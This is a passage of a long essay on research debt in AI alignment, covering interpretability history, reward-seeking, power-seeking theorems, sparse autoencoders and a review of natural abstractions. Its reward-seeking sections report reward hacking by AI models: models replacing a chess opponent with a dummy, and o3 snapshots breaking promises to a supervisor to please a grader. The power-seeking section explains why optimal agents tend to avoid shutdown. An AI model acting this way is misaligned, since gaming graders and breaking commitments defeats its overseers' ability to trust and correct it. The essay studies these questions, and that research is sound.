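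Olah, a leading member of the group that Casper criticised, helped to name research debt in 2017. But he and his co-authors wrote little about the entanglement literature in their 2017 and 2020 papers on neurons. Casper thinks they knew about it, and adds that a 2022 paper from the same line of work discussed it much more thoroughly. So being aware of research debt is probably not enough to prevent it.

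Saphra and Wiegreffe largely confirm Casper's account and explain how it happened. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on image classifiers from the usual method of highlighting the pixels that affected an answer. His approach was new for image classifiers, but in 2021 his group turned to language models, where other people had pursued similar goals with similar methods for years. Researchers in natural language processing then complained on social media that the newcomers were rediscovering their results. An influential guide also miscredited activation patching, which means copying part of a network's internal state from one run to another to see what changes. The guide traced the technique to a 2022 paper, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

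The two groups have since moved closer together. By 2024 they were inviting each other's researchers to speak, and the newcomers had begun publishing at general machine-learning conferences, though seldom at the specialist language ones. Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, and it came out in a peer-reviewed journal in September 2025. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with much of the subject's popularity, so the newcomers' isolation may have harmed the field less than the complaints suggest.

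If separation between fields does real damage, two fields that work on the same problem should seldom cite each other, and one should struggle with something the other has already solved. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) checked for both in research on reward models and evaluation metrics. Both score a model's answers, but developers use reward models to train a model and evaluation metrics to measure how good it is. A rough keyword-based count found that fewer than 10% of the citations in one field went to the other.

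Gehrmann then turned to a reward-model test in which a program has to pick the translation that human judges preferred. The test's creators had found that large models struggled with its harder half, and had called for more sophisticated methods. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on that half.

| Translation | GPT-4o, % correct | Aya Expanse 32B, % correct | CometKiwi, % correct |
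|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

The old metric was the best of the three for translation into Chinese and nearly the best for translation into German, even though it has about 550 million parameters and Aya has 32 billion. It was clearly the worst for translation into English, and its average over the four rows is 68%, against about 72% for each of the large models. Reward-model researchers could have learned something here from translation researchers, who had solved only half of the problem themselves.

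Other researchers have measured how separate research communities are without studying what harm the separation does. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compared work on AI safety with work on AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same community, and that 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two. But among authors with at least two papers, 51% had a publication record that mixed the two subjects. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears.

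Most fields are insular to some degree. According to *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), researchers in natural language processing, machine learning and computer vision cite their own communities 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they chose papers at random. That study counts citations, while Roytburg and Miller count co-authors, so comparing them can't show whether alignment is more insular than most fields. None of these researchers estimated how much work people had repeated. Some repetition is also useful, since a second group that independently reaches the same result has checked the first group's work.

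### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to alignment forums, is concerned with a different audience, company leaders and policymakers. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if they can understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't release an AI system while it remained unsolved. They may release a system despite an illegible problem, because they can't see it or don't grasp why it matters. He concludes that work on legible problems does little good and may do harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. He thinks it is better to make an illegible problem legible, and that doing so is almost as good as solving it.

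Suppose researchers will solve a legible problem by 2030 and an illegible one by 2034. Leaders wait only for the legible one, so they release their system in 2030, four years too early. Solving the legible problem a year sooner moves the release to 2029, five years too early. If researchers instead solve the illegible problem a year sooner, in 2033, leaders still release in 2030, three years too early. But if somebody explains the illegible problem well enough for leaders to take it seriously, they wait until 2034. In this example, only the explanation prevents an unsafe release.

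This depends on leaders waiting for problems they understand, and several readers doubted that they would. If they release in 2030 whatever happens, solving the legible problem early does no harm, and explaining the less legible one helps only if it attracts people who can solve it by then. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". That is weak evidence about what leaders would do with a much more dangerous system. Wei Dai answered that his argument still works if we replace legible problems with those that would delay a release. But for most companies he gave only a few obvious examples, such as a model that helps terrorists or says it wants to exterminate humanity. If few other problems would delay a release, his argument gives little reason to stop working on the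 rest.

Other readers accepted some of the reasoning but disagreed about the conclusion. One thought researchers should work on a problem when it is most legible, because by then it shows up in existing systems and they can run experiments on it. Wei Dai had compared problems that were equally easy to work on, but in practice legible problems are usually easier. Wei Dai also mentions an objection he attributes to Christiano, that solving a legible problem is sometimes a necessary step towards solving an illegible one. Wentworth was less worried about false confidence than about the methods themselves, since he thinks progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example was training with human feedback.

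Perhaps the most useful reply came from a reader who thought the two camps might agree on the logic but disagree about which problems are legible. Researchers who work on today's systems may believe that company executives don't yet understand many of the practical problems, in which case these researchers are already doing what Wei Dai recommends. The same reader found the essential reasoning in a 2023 talk by the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, but Wei Dai thought it terrible that nobody had written down such a simple argument in two or three decades. The field was missing an idea if he is right, but if his readers are right, many people already had it and nobody had explained it, as Olah and Carter would expect.

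His argument supports explanation more clearly than it supports digestion. In a follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he lists problems such as the concentration of power after AI surpasses people, the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously, and the need for AI systems that are good at philosophy. Few of these have a large body of sound research to distill. Someone who wants a minister or a chief executive to take one of these problems seriously may first have to work out a convincing version of the argument, which would be new conceptual work.

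If Wei Dai is right, we should expect companies to delay systems over problems that people have managed to explain to them, and to release systems with equally serious problems that nobody has managed to explain. A researcher could start to check this by comparing the reasons companies give for delays with the concerns outsiders raised beforehand, although companies don't always give their real reasons. Nobody who replied to Dai's post had tried this. On the Effective Altruism Forum, six people had marked agreement with the post and nobody had marked disagreement when a reader checked, and users were still citing the argument in May 2026, but this doesn't tell us how companies behave.

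Wei Dai is not optimistic about carrying out his own advice. At the end of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he says it is hard not to feel some hopelessness about explaining all these problems to the people who need to understand them. He suggests there is some hope that future AI advisers might understand them instead. That would require AI that is good at philosophy, which is already one of the problems on his list.

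## How much existing alignment writing is wrong or out of date?

Whether alignment researchers should spend more time on earlier work depends partly on how much of it is sound. People on both sides call old ideas "wrong", but they use the word for four different conditions, and each needs a different response:

- False. The argument has a gap, or the evidence contradicts it. People should stop repeating the claim.
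- True, but about systems nobody builds. AIXI, for example, is a mathematical definition of a perfect learner that no computer could run. AIXI would seize control of its own reward, but this tells us little about the systems that companies train. Readers need to know what the claim covers.
- Superseded. The claim or method was reasonable, but something else now does the job better. Readers need to know about the replacement.
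- Unsettled. Informed people still disagree, or nobody has run the test that would decide the matter. A good summary leaves the question open.

It can be hard to tell which condition applies, even for some of the best-known ideas in alignment.

### Do trained systems seek reward?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a program called a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Textbooks describe the aim as maximising reward, and many alignment researchers concluded that a capable system would want reward for its own sake. It would then have a motive to take over the machinery that assigns the scores and set them as high as possible, which is known as wireheading.

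In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" that trained systems would not mainly pursue reward, though he had once believed they would. He imagined a person who trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was computing just before, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. When the robot later becomes clever enough to understand what the button does, its training has still never strengthened a decision to go after the button, so it has no particular reason to press it. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that cares about buttons instead of rubbish.

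Turner answered the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for organisms that pass on their genes, yet it didn't produce people whose main aim is to copy their genes. Turner therefore distrusted any argument that starts from reward-seeking without other support.

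He had worked this out mainly for one family of algorithms. He also wrote that starting from a language model pretrained on a huge amount of human text would change the analysis in ways he hadn't studied. Leading AI companies now start from such models.

By 2025 these companies' models were cheating often enough that many people thought Turner had been wrong. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes an experiment by Palisade, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Researchers there told several models to beat a strong chess program, and OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes tried to replace their opponent with a dummy version. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had already argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the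 forum LessWrong, asked for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms these are.

Turner answered in 2025 that people use "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour. A system may try to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that computes it. Or it may get a good score in an unintended way, such as by writing code that contains the expected test answers and doesn't solve the problem. He thought nearly everything people had seen was the second kind, which his argument had never ruled out. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner also admitted that he had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed before he remembered what he had actually claimed. If he could misremember his own argument after three years, his readers probably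 will too.

He did withdraw one argument from 2022, that a system can't learn to seek reward early in training because it doesn't yet know what reward is. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already be thinking about it when training begins to strengthen some of their thoughts. He considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, but still predicted that nobody would see it arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning.

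*Confusion around the term reward hacking* divides the same term differently, separating a flawed reward function that strengthens bad behaviour during training from a model that cheats on a task it has been given. A model can learn to flatter users because its training rewarded flattery, without cheating on any stated task. It can also learn to cheat on tests even though every label in its training was correct. The author added that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet observed a reward-seeker.

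*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports results that make this harder to maintain. A model that pursues its developers' intentions behaves the same as one that pursues its grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and the users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy used the style its grader preferred, the model was basing its behaviour on the grader.

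They applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The change was much smaller when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and left out the grader, so the snapshots had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

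The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding styles. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Whatever the documents said, a model that aimed only to finish tasks would have broken its promise, and one that aimed only to be honest would have kept it. In another test, a user asked a late snapshot for a random odd number. Stray text nearby described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

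Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right target for all three on short programming tasks, but on three of the four evaluations it placed the user-pleasing model slightly closer to the grader than to the users. The increase across o3's training was also small or uncertain on two of the four main evaluations. These training snapshots were never public, so the results show what reinforcement learning can produce before safety training, not how the finished o3 behaves.

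*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, points out that reward-seeking and reward hacking don't imply each other. A model may have learned one simple trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any representation of a grader. The paper also defines reward-seeking more loosely than Turner does, requiring only that a model's behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. Turner's 2025 prediction is about systems that reliably choose reward over finishing the task and also interfere with the reward signal, and the honesty tests didn't measure interference. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* objects to describing late o3 as merely a reward-seeker, and argues that the right interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

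The old claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition is still false, and Turner was right to attack it. His further claim, that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward, is unsettled and looks weaker than it did in 2022. Someone who learned only his correction would be poorly prepared for the 2026 results. Some alignment researchers doubt that it matters much in practice whether systems pursue reward, since a deployed system may have no reward signal to tamper with and a model that cheats is a problem whatever its goal. Others reply that it affects which defences are worth building, because protecting the reward machinery would matter much more if systems pursued the signal itself.

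### What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Turner also led the work on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper that alignment researchers often cite as mathematical support for the fear that advanced AI will try to gain control. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. The theorems cover simplified worlds with a finite number of states. Power here means roughly how well a system could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

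Suppose a system can go left, which leads only to being switched off, or right, where it can choose among three other end states. Suppose also that the four end states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the optimal policy goes left in those 6 and right in the other 18. It usually goes right, even though nobody has programmed the system to avoid being switched off, because the side with more end states is more likely to include the best one.

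The theorems extend this to a large class of worlds. If one choice leaves a system with a copy of every option that another choice leaves, plus some more, then the first choice is optimal for most reward functions, provided that the system gives enough weight to the distant future. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, the first choice will be at least as good as the second in at least half of the results.

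Many readers took the theorems as evidence that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning will tend to seek power. That conclusion requires two more assumptions. The first is that developers won't pick one of the 6 cases in which the system accepts being switched off, but they may be able to, because they don't choose reward functions by shuffling. The second is that training produces something close to an optimal policy. In his 2022 argument about reward, Turner pointed out that the proofs that a learning algorithm will find the optimal policy rest on conditions that don't hold in the real world. They typically require the system to try everything, and a real system that did so would quickly destroy itself.

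In his 2021 interview with Filan, Turner was already calling maximisation an unnatural frame for producing the properties we want from a transformative AI, a view he based on his power-seeking paper. A maximiser considers all the outcomes it could bring about and picks the best, however extreme. He has since written that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the paper, because it may mislead people into thinking that optimal policies help predict what trained systems will do.

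The paper's mathematics is sound, so there would be nothing to retract in the usual sense, but the theorems are about systems nobody builds. Power-seeking could still be likely in the systems people do build, because the theorems were only one argument for expecting it. An explanation of the paper would be useful if it spent as much space on the two missing steps as on the proofs.

### Do sparse autoencoders find what a model is thinking about?

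A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network meant to untangle a larger network's polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and is trained to reconstruct the larger network's activity as accurately as possible by combining only a few patterns at a time. Researchers hoped that each pattern would correspond to one concept a person could name, such as "legal language" or, more usefully for safety, "intent to deceive".

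This research programme was attractive because the method needs no labelled examples, researchers had scaled it up to the largest models, and many of the entries seemed to make sense. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, sparse autoencoders had been the hot topic of mechanistic interpretability for a year and a half by early 2025. Yet few researchers had rigorously compared them with standard methods. Most judged a sparse autoencoder by how well it rebuilt the original activity, which is a poor measure of whether it is useful in practice.

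Researchers had some practical success with sparse autoencoders, using them to find and remove bias in classifiers and to find misaligned features in a model that predicts human preferences. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that each of these studies examined a single example in detail, and that some chose their comparisons more rigorously than others. It also reports finding surprisingly few published negative results.

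In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from those in the training data. Linear probes are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to recognise one concept in a model's activity. The probes did better and needed little compute. This result and parallel work led the team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

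Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried sparse autoencoders on other tasks, such as finding spurious correlations and spotting poor-quality datasets. The results looked promising at first, but simple methods did about as well. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe repeatedly being "initially tricked" by a good result, then looking hard for a strong method to compare it with and finding that the advantage disappeared. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this paper and the DeepMind report, so the two negative results are less independent than they look. But the researchers were hardly biased against the method, since they say they had really wanted it to win.

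In 2026 Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew in advance. The February version of their paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that the method recovered only 9% of those features. The version at the International Conference on Machine Learning reported that three of four leading designs recovered 7–9%, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore rebuild a network's activity fairly well from the wrong parts, much as you can make 10 from 6 and 4 when the original numbers were 7 and 3. Real networks may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check against.

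Sparse autoencoders still have defenders. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results mostly concern concepts researchers already had in mind. If you know what you are looking for and have labelled examples, you can train a probe. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful when you don't know what to look for, and they say this distinction separates the existing failures from the successes.

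Sparse autoencoders can be unreliable even with a definite target, as an example from 2026 shows. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic wanted to know when a model was aware of its grader without saying so. Linear probes and a newer tool that describes a network's activity in ordinary language both found signs of this, but sparse autoencoders did not. Anthropic suspected that either the dictionary lacked the relevant features or its procedure for interpreting the entries was inadequate. This fits Peng and colleagues' view, because Anthropic was looking for something it could already name.

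Linear probes, an older and simpler tool, now outperform sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts. It is unsettled whether sparse autoencoders are good at discovering unknown ones. An excellent 2024 tutorial on sparse autoencoders could have got all the mathematics right and still left readers with too high an opinion of the method. Correcting that opinion required comparisons with simple alternatives.

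### Did older writing avoid being tested?

A more sweeping criticism is that much alignment theory can't be tested, so it can't be shown to be wrong. Turner has complained that words like "pre-paradigmatic" shield alignment "theorizing" from falsification. He didn't think it was a coincidence that so many standard ideas make no testable predictions until AI systems begin to improve very rapidly.

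Matthew Barnett, who became heavily involved in LessWrong's alignment discussions in 2019, agreed with Turner's sentiment but made a different complaint. He said that in 2019 he had thought people held firm views about the systems that would come before superintelligence, and hadn't thought they were deliberately building theories that nobody could test. He was bothered that people later played those views down.

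Barnett's example was a 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about a household robot. If you ask the robot to clean a room and forget to mention the vase, it may break the vase, because its instructions gave it no reason to be careful. Barnett imagined that somebody builds a robot by 2029 that cleans well, breaks nothing and lets you switch it off. He thought it would be natural to conclude that people had solved a substantial part of the problem as the post described it, but he expected many LessWrong users to say that this had never been the hard part. If he is right, the old writing made a testable claim, and people changed its meaning when the evidence came in.

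Several of the people involved replied, including Paul Christiano, who said he had repeatedly written that AI systems would be good at predicting what people disapprove of long before they became catastrophically dangerous. His main worries had been systems whose plans are too clever for people to understand, and systems that behave well until they have a chance to take over. In 2018 he had made numerical forecasts, including a 7.5% chance that reinforcement learning over short tasks would produce transformative AI by 2028. But he shared some of Barnett's frustration. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, had been overconfident, since AI systems had become useful research assistants much earlier than a reader of Yudkowsky would have expected.

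Christiano admitted that he had been wrong to expect reinforcement learning over long tasks to use most of the computing power, since it had turned out to be much less important. A later reader asked whether he had been less wrong than he thought, now that companies were training reasoning models. Højmark and colleagues say that leading companies are still scaling up reinforcement learning massively, so Christiano may have withdrawn his prediction too soon.

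Shah called some of his own earlier views clearly wrong. When he joined the field in 2017, he thought the task was to write down a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, for an AI to maximise. He had moved away from this view by 2019. But he warned against reading too much into papers and posts written for a machine-learning audience, because researchers couldn't always say in them why they were doing the work. He had heard of a reviewer who found a paper technically solid but rejected it because it was motivated by the safety of general AI, which the reviewer didn't believe in.

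Another participant quoted an old comment to show that some people had made the distinction at the time. The commenter feared that methods for stopping today's robots from breaking vases might make matters worse if they failed for much more intelligent systems. Barnett read the comment as a demand for solutions that keep working as systems improve, and thought it was weak evidence that people had considered the robot problem easy.

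The charge that older writing avoided being tested doesn't apply to Shah's post or Christiano's forecasts, but it does fit claims about what happens only after AI far surpasses people, since evidence from today's models can't refute them. Those claims are unsettled but not empty, because a careful reader could still find mistakes in the arguments for them. Barnett's complaint about memory is harder to dismiss. If the field had better records of what its members predicted and how confident they were, it wouldn't need to argue about what they said.

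### Has anyone measured how much is wrong?

Nobody has measured the share of alignment writing that is wrong. The closest substitute is a series of surveys of what people are working on. When the 2023 forerunner of Arb Research's 2025 review came out, its editor, Gavin Leech, wrote that the active research agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. He also complained that the field had almost no common knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned or renamed, or why.

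An agenda can end for many reasons, and a dropped one may have been correct, so the rate of failure may not be as high as that sounds. The survey says that most of the staff of Ought, a non-profit that built AI research assistants, had moved to a new organisation, and that the details were unclear. It estimates that another agenda, on the brain circuits behind social instincts, had a single full-time researcher, so one resignation could have ended it. The editors included Yudkowsky's criteria for judging alignment organisations but deliberately left out the scores. Popular agendas may also be mistaken. Interpretability was so popular in 2023 that Leech thought it probably had enough people already, but the 2025 edition included DeepMind's decision to cut back on sparse autoencoders, an interpretability technique.

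Any measurement would also depend on what one counts. The three cases above involve only a few pieces of writing, but they contain claims in every condition:

| Claim | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition | False |
| Trained systems won't mainly pursue reward | Unsettled |
| Optimal policies keep their options open for most reward functions | True, but about systems nobody builds |
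| Sparse autoencoders are a good way to detect a known concept | Superseded |
| Sparse autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts | Unsettled |

Only one of the five claims is plainly false, but a reader who took any of the other four as settled fact about today's AI would also be misled. The share that is wrong is 20% if we count only false claims, 40% if we add superseded ones, and 100% if we count all four conditions. These ideas are famous and attract more criticism than most, so we can't infer from them how much of the other writing would hold up under the same scrutiny.

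Every version of the argument therefore relies on a guess at *s*, the share of earlier work that is sound. Estimating it would require a random sample of papers and posts, with at least two people independently judging whether the main claims are sound. The estimate would also need a date, because one from 2022 would already be out of date.

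## Does explaining a flawed idea spread the error or expose it?

Someone who explains a flawed idea may pass the flaw on to readers, or may notice it and warn them. Nobody knows how much alignment writing is sound, so it matters a lot which happens more often.

### Ten opinions from one summary

In 2018 Rohin Shah began the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly email that summarised new papers and posts and gave his opinion of them. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he discussed the only risk of the newsletter he thought important enough to cover. Nearly everyone in the field read it, so it could start an information cascade and leave people far too confident in what they had read there.

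Suppose a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and the summaries are right four times out of five. Someone who reads a summary supporting the claim should put the odds that it is true at 4 to 1. Another researcher hasn't read the summary but knows ten colleagues who believe the claim. If she assumes each of them checked it independently and is right four times out of five, she will multiply the odds by four ten times and conclude that they are about a million to one. But if all ten got the claim from the same summary, the odds are still 4 to 1.

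Shah was "not too worried", because the newsletter covered so much that he doubted any single idea could spread widely through it, since some readers would always forget. The possible exceptions were the big ideas he often repeated. His main example was his opposition to the way of thinking about AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that way of thinking was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He would also have been surprised if established researchers adopted a big idea only because their colleagues believed it, though he thought they might give their colleagues' opinions too much weight.

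His example is a poor test. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were famous and had many defenders, so most people who read Shah's criticism already knew the other side. A cascade is more likely with a modest claim that few readers have reason to question, like the one about muscle disease that Greenberg traced through medical reviews.

Shah also had little chance of learning that a summary was wrong. Apart from one colleague he talked to often, people commented on the newsletter's content only once every three or four weeks. He thought this was most likely because he told readers things they hadn't known but agreed with once they read them. Readers who accept new claims that easily will probably accept some wrong ones.

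### Explaining as a way of checking

The skills Wentworth asked for in *Call For Distillers* do not include finding mistakes. One reader asked whether distillers should look for mistakes, and assumed they would start work only once people had some confidence in the original claims.

Another commenter doubted that explaining and research are separate activities. They argued that someone trying to understand a result in order to teach it may notice a mistake, or find that the whole result is wrong, and that this is original research. The commenter, an active researcher, had spent much of the previous five months on explanatory writing and expected to have learned more from writing it than anyone else would from reading it.

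A mathematician who works in both arithmetic and enumerative geometry described what happens when people skip this work. In arithmetic geometry, authors have to explain themselves thoroughly. In enumerative geometry, which counts the curves or other shapes that meet given conditions, poor and incomplete explanations are standard. This sometimes lets people move faster, but it leaves gaps in the foundations that cause a lot of pain later, and sometimes the critical point is in details that nobody wrote down. The mathematician's main complaint was a lack of rigour, which often goes along with a lack of explanation but isn't the same thing.

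These comments give good reasons to expect explainers to find errors, but they don't show how often that happens or whether anyone benefits. The best test so far is a review of Wentworth's own research.

### What the natural abstractions review found

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long explanation and critique of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. They met Wentworth to check their understanding and showed him a draft. Lang worked on the critique as part of a training programme for new alignment researchers.

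According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different minds living in the same world will learn much the same high-level concepts. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of its hairs is moving, because the effects of those tiny movements fade before they could matter to the mouse. Almost any other animal or machine that had to deal with the cat would also track its position and direction. If AI systems share our concepts in this way, it should be easier to find those concepts inside them and to tell them what we want.

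Wentworth also proposed a mathematical account of which concepts are natural abstractions. He proposed that they depend only on information repeated across many parts of a system. The speed of a spinning gear is repeated in this way, but the exact motion of one of its atoms is not.

Wentworth had developed these ideas over several years in a long series of posts. The reviewers separated them into nine narrower claims, which made it easier to see which were obvious, which were daring and which were supported by theorems. One claim, missing from Wentworth's usual summary, is that the useful concepts form a roughly discrete set. A mind might track a gear's speed and its temperature, but not some arbitrary blend such as the speed squared times the temperature. If this claim were false, two minds could discard the same atomic detail and still end up with concepts that don't match.

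They then turned two of Wentworth's proof sketches into formal proofs. Chan proved the Telephone Theorem, which is about what survives when information passes through many steps. Suppose a message passes along a line of people, each of whom hears only the person before. The amount that each version tells you about the original can never rise from one step to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. Once it has, you could draw almost the same conclusions about the original from one version as from the next, and those conclusions are the summary that gets through.

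For example, suppose the message is a colour and a number. Each person repeats the colour correctly but has a 50% chance of replacing the number with a random one. After ten people, the chance that nobody has replaced the number is about one in a thousand. After many more people, only the colour still depends on the original message.

Wentworth had cited this theorem as a reason to think that distant parts of a large system interact only through a fairly small summary. The reviewers pointed out that the theorem doesn't limit the summary's size. It still holds if everyone in the chain repeats the whole message perfectly, in which case the "summary" is the entire message. Our universe may well have small summaries at large distances, and the reviewers thought it did, but the evidence for this comes from observation, not from the theorem.

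The reviewers also found a misleading statement in one of Wentworth's own summaries. His original post had a section explaining that the surviving quantity need not be exactly equal from one step to the next. A later project update left this out and described information as either perfectly conserved, by exactly equal quantities, or completely lost. The reviewers guessed that a significant number of people had missed the point, especially those who knew the theorem only from a summary. In this case an explanation did spread an error, even though Wentworth understood the result better than anyone.

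Lang proved the second result, the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. It applies to large systems in which each part interacts directly with only a few others. If a handful of numbers captures all the information such a system holds about some unknown quantity, then most of the system must follow a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the bell curve. Wentworth hoped to use this to show that once you know a system's natural abstractions, the remaining detail is simple to describe. He mentioned a proof in a 2022 update, but when the reviewers asked about it, he said that it was wrong and that he now thought there was an 80% chance the claim itself was false. Anyone relying on the public record would still have expected a proof.

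### The gaps, and Wentworth's answer

The reviewers thought there had been significant conceptual progress, but they didn't accept Wentworth's estimate that the core theory was "80% nailed down". They had four main complaints about the theory:

- Infinite limits. The theorems describe what happens infinitely far away, but the concepts we care about matter at ordinary distances. A gear's speed matters to somebody standing next to it, and is lost in the noise long before you reach another galaxy.
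- The choice of variables. Suppose you know that two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Each particle's position then tells you something about the other's, so there is redundant information. You could equally describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do. In the reviewers' example the redundancy then disappears, although nothing physical has changed.
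- Encoding. The theory measures how much information a system holds, not how hard it is to use. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but it is useless to someone without the key. Two minds could share a concept by the theory's standard and still be unable to translate between their versions of it.
- Missing support. The theorems don't address several of the main claims, including the claim that the summaries are small, which Wentworth had described as basically proven.

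They also criticised the way he worked. He described the hypothesis as mostly a matter for experiment, and three times in 2021 he seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. By 2023, nobody had published a major test. He also left much of the formal work to others. Both theorems had been public for about a year and a half before anyone wrote full proofs, and even then the claims about redundant information had only rough sketches.

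Wentworth agreed with much of this. He said encoding and finite systems had been his main concerns for the past month or two. He admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" about small summaries, and that the step from his theorem to that conclusion arguably did not hold in general.

He disputed the complaint about variables, arguing that physical influence is local and that this is a strong reason to divide the world into neighbouring patches rather than arbitrary mixtures of distant ones. One reviewer was tentatively sceptical, since the centre of mass of many particles looks like a reasonable variable and isn't local. A colleague noticed a resemblance to a problem in quantum mechanics and sent a physicist to the review. The physicist reported that researchers in that field had met the same problem, and that several of them also relied on locality to solve it. This exchange probably wouldn't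 have happened without the review.

Wentworth also defended his informality. He thought academics make their work easier to defend than is good for finding the truth, and that formalising an idea before you know the right way to do it is a mistake. He had run some simple experiments on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and said he ran experiments when they would help him find the right answers. In an earlier update he mentioned two others that he never wrote up. An attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, basically failed, while a related attempt on an image-generating network went quite well. One of the reviewers replied that more precision would help Wentworth reach useful results faster, and that his style of argument probably worked for very few readers.

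The review exposed many flaws, most of them overstatements. None of the theorems it checked turned out to be false. Wentworth already knew about several of the gaps, and the main change was that readers could now see them too.

### Was the review useful?

One of the three authors reviewed it later for LessWrong's annual review of older posts. They still thought it was a very good explanation and a good critique, and were proud of the nine-part breakdown, but were less sure that it had been particularly useful. They had wanted to help junior researchers, some of whom seemed excited about natural abstractions and were too optimistic about the progress. By the time of the review, people seemed to discuss the subject much less, so fewer needed an introduction or a warning.

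The author didn't claim credit for the fall in interest. They offered several guesses about its cause, including that many people had become more pessimistic without saying so publicly. They regretted trying to make the review comprehensive, and would now concentrate on a few key points. They also thought it hadn't made clear enough how much less optimistic its authors were than Wentworth. They still believed that explanations and critiques that take this much effort can be a very good use of time.

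The review worked as intended for at least one reader, who said they returned to it repeatedly to explain the hypothesis because it was the first thing they could share that people understood after a single post. Anyone who learned the hypothesis that way also read about the gaps.

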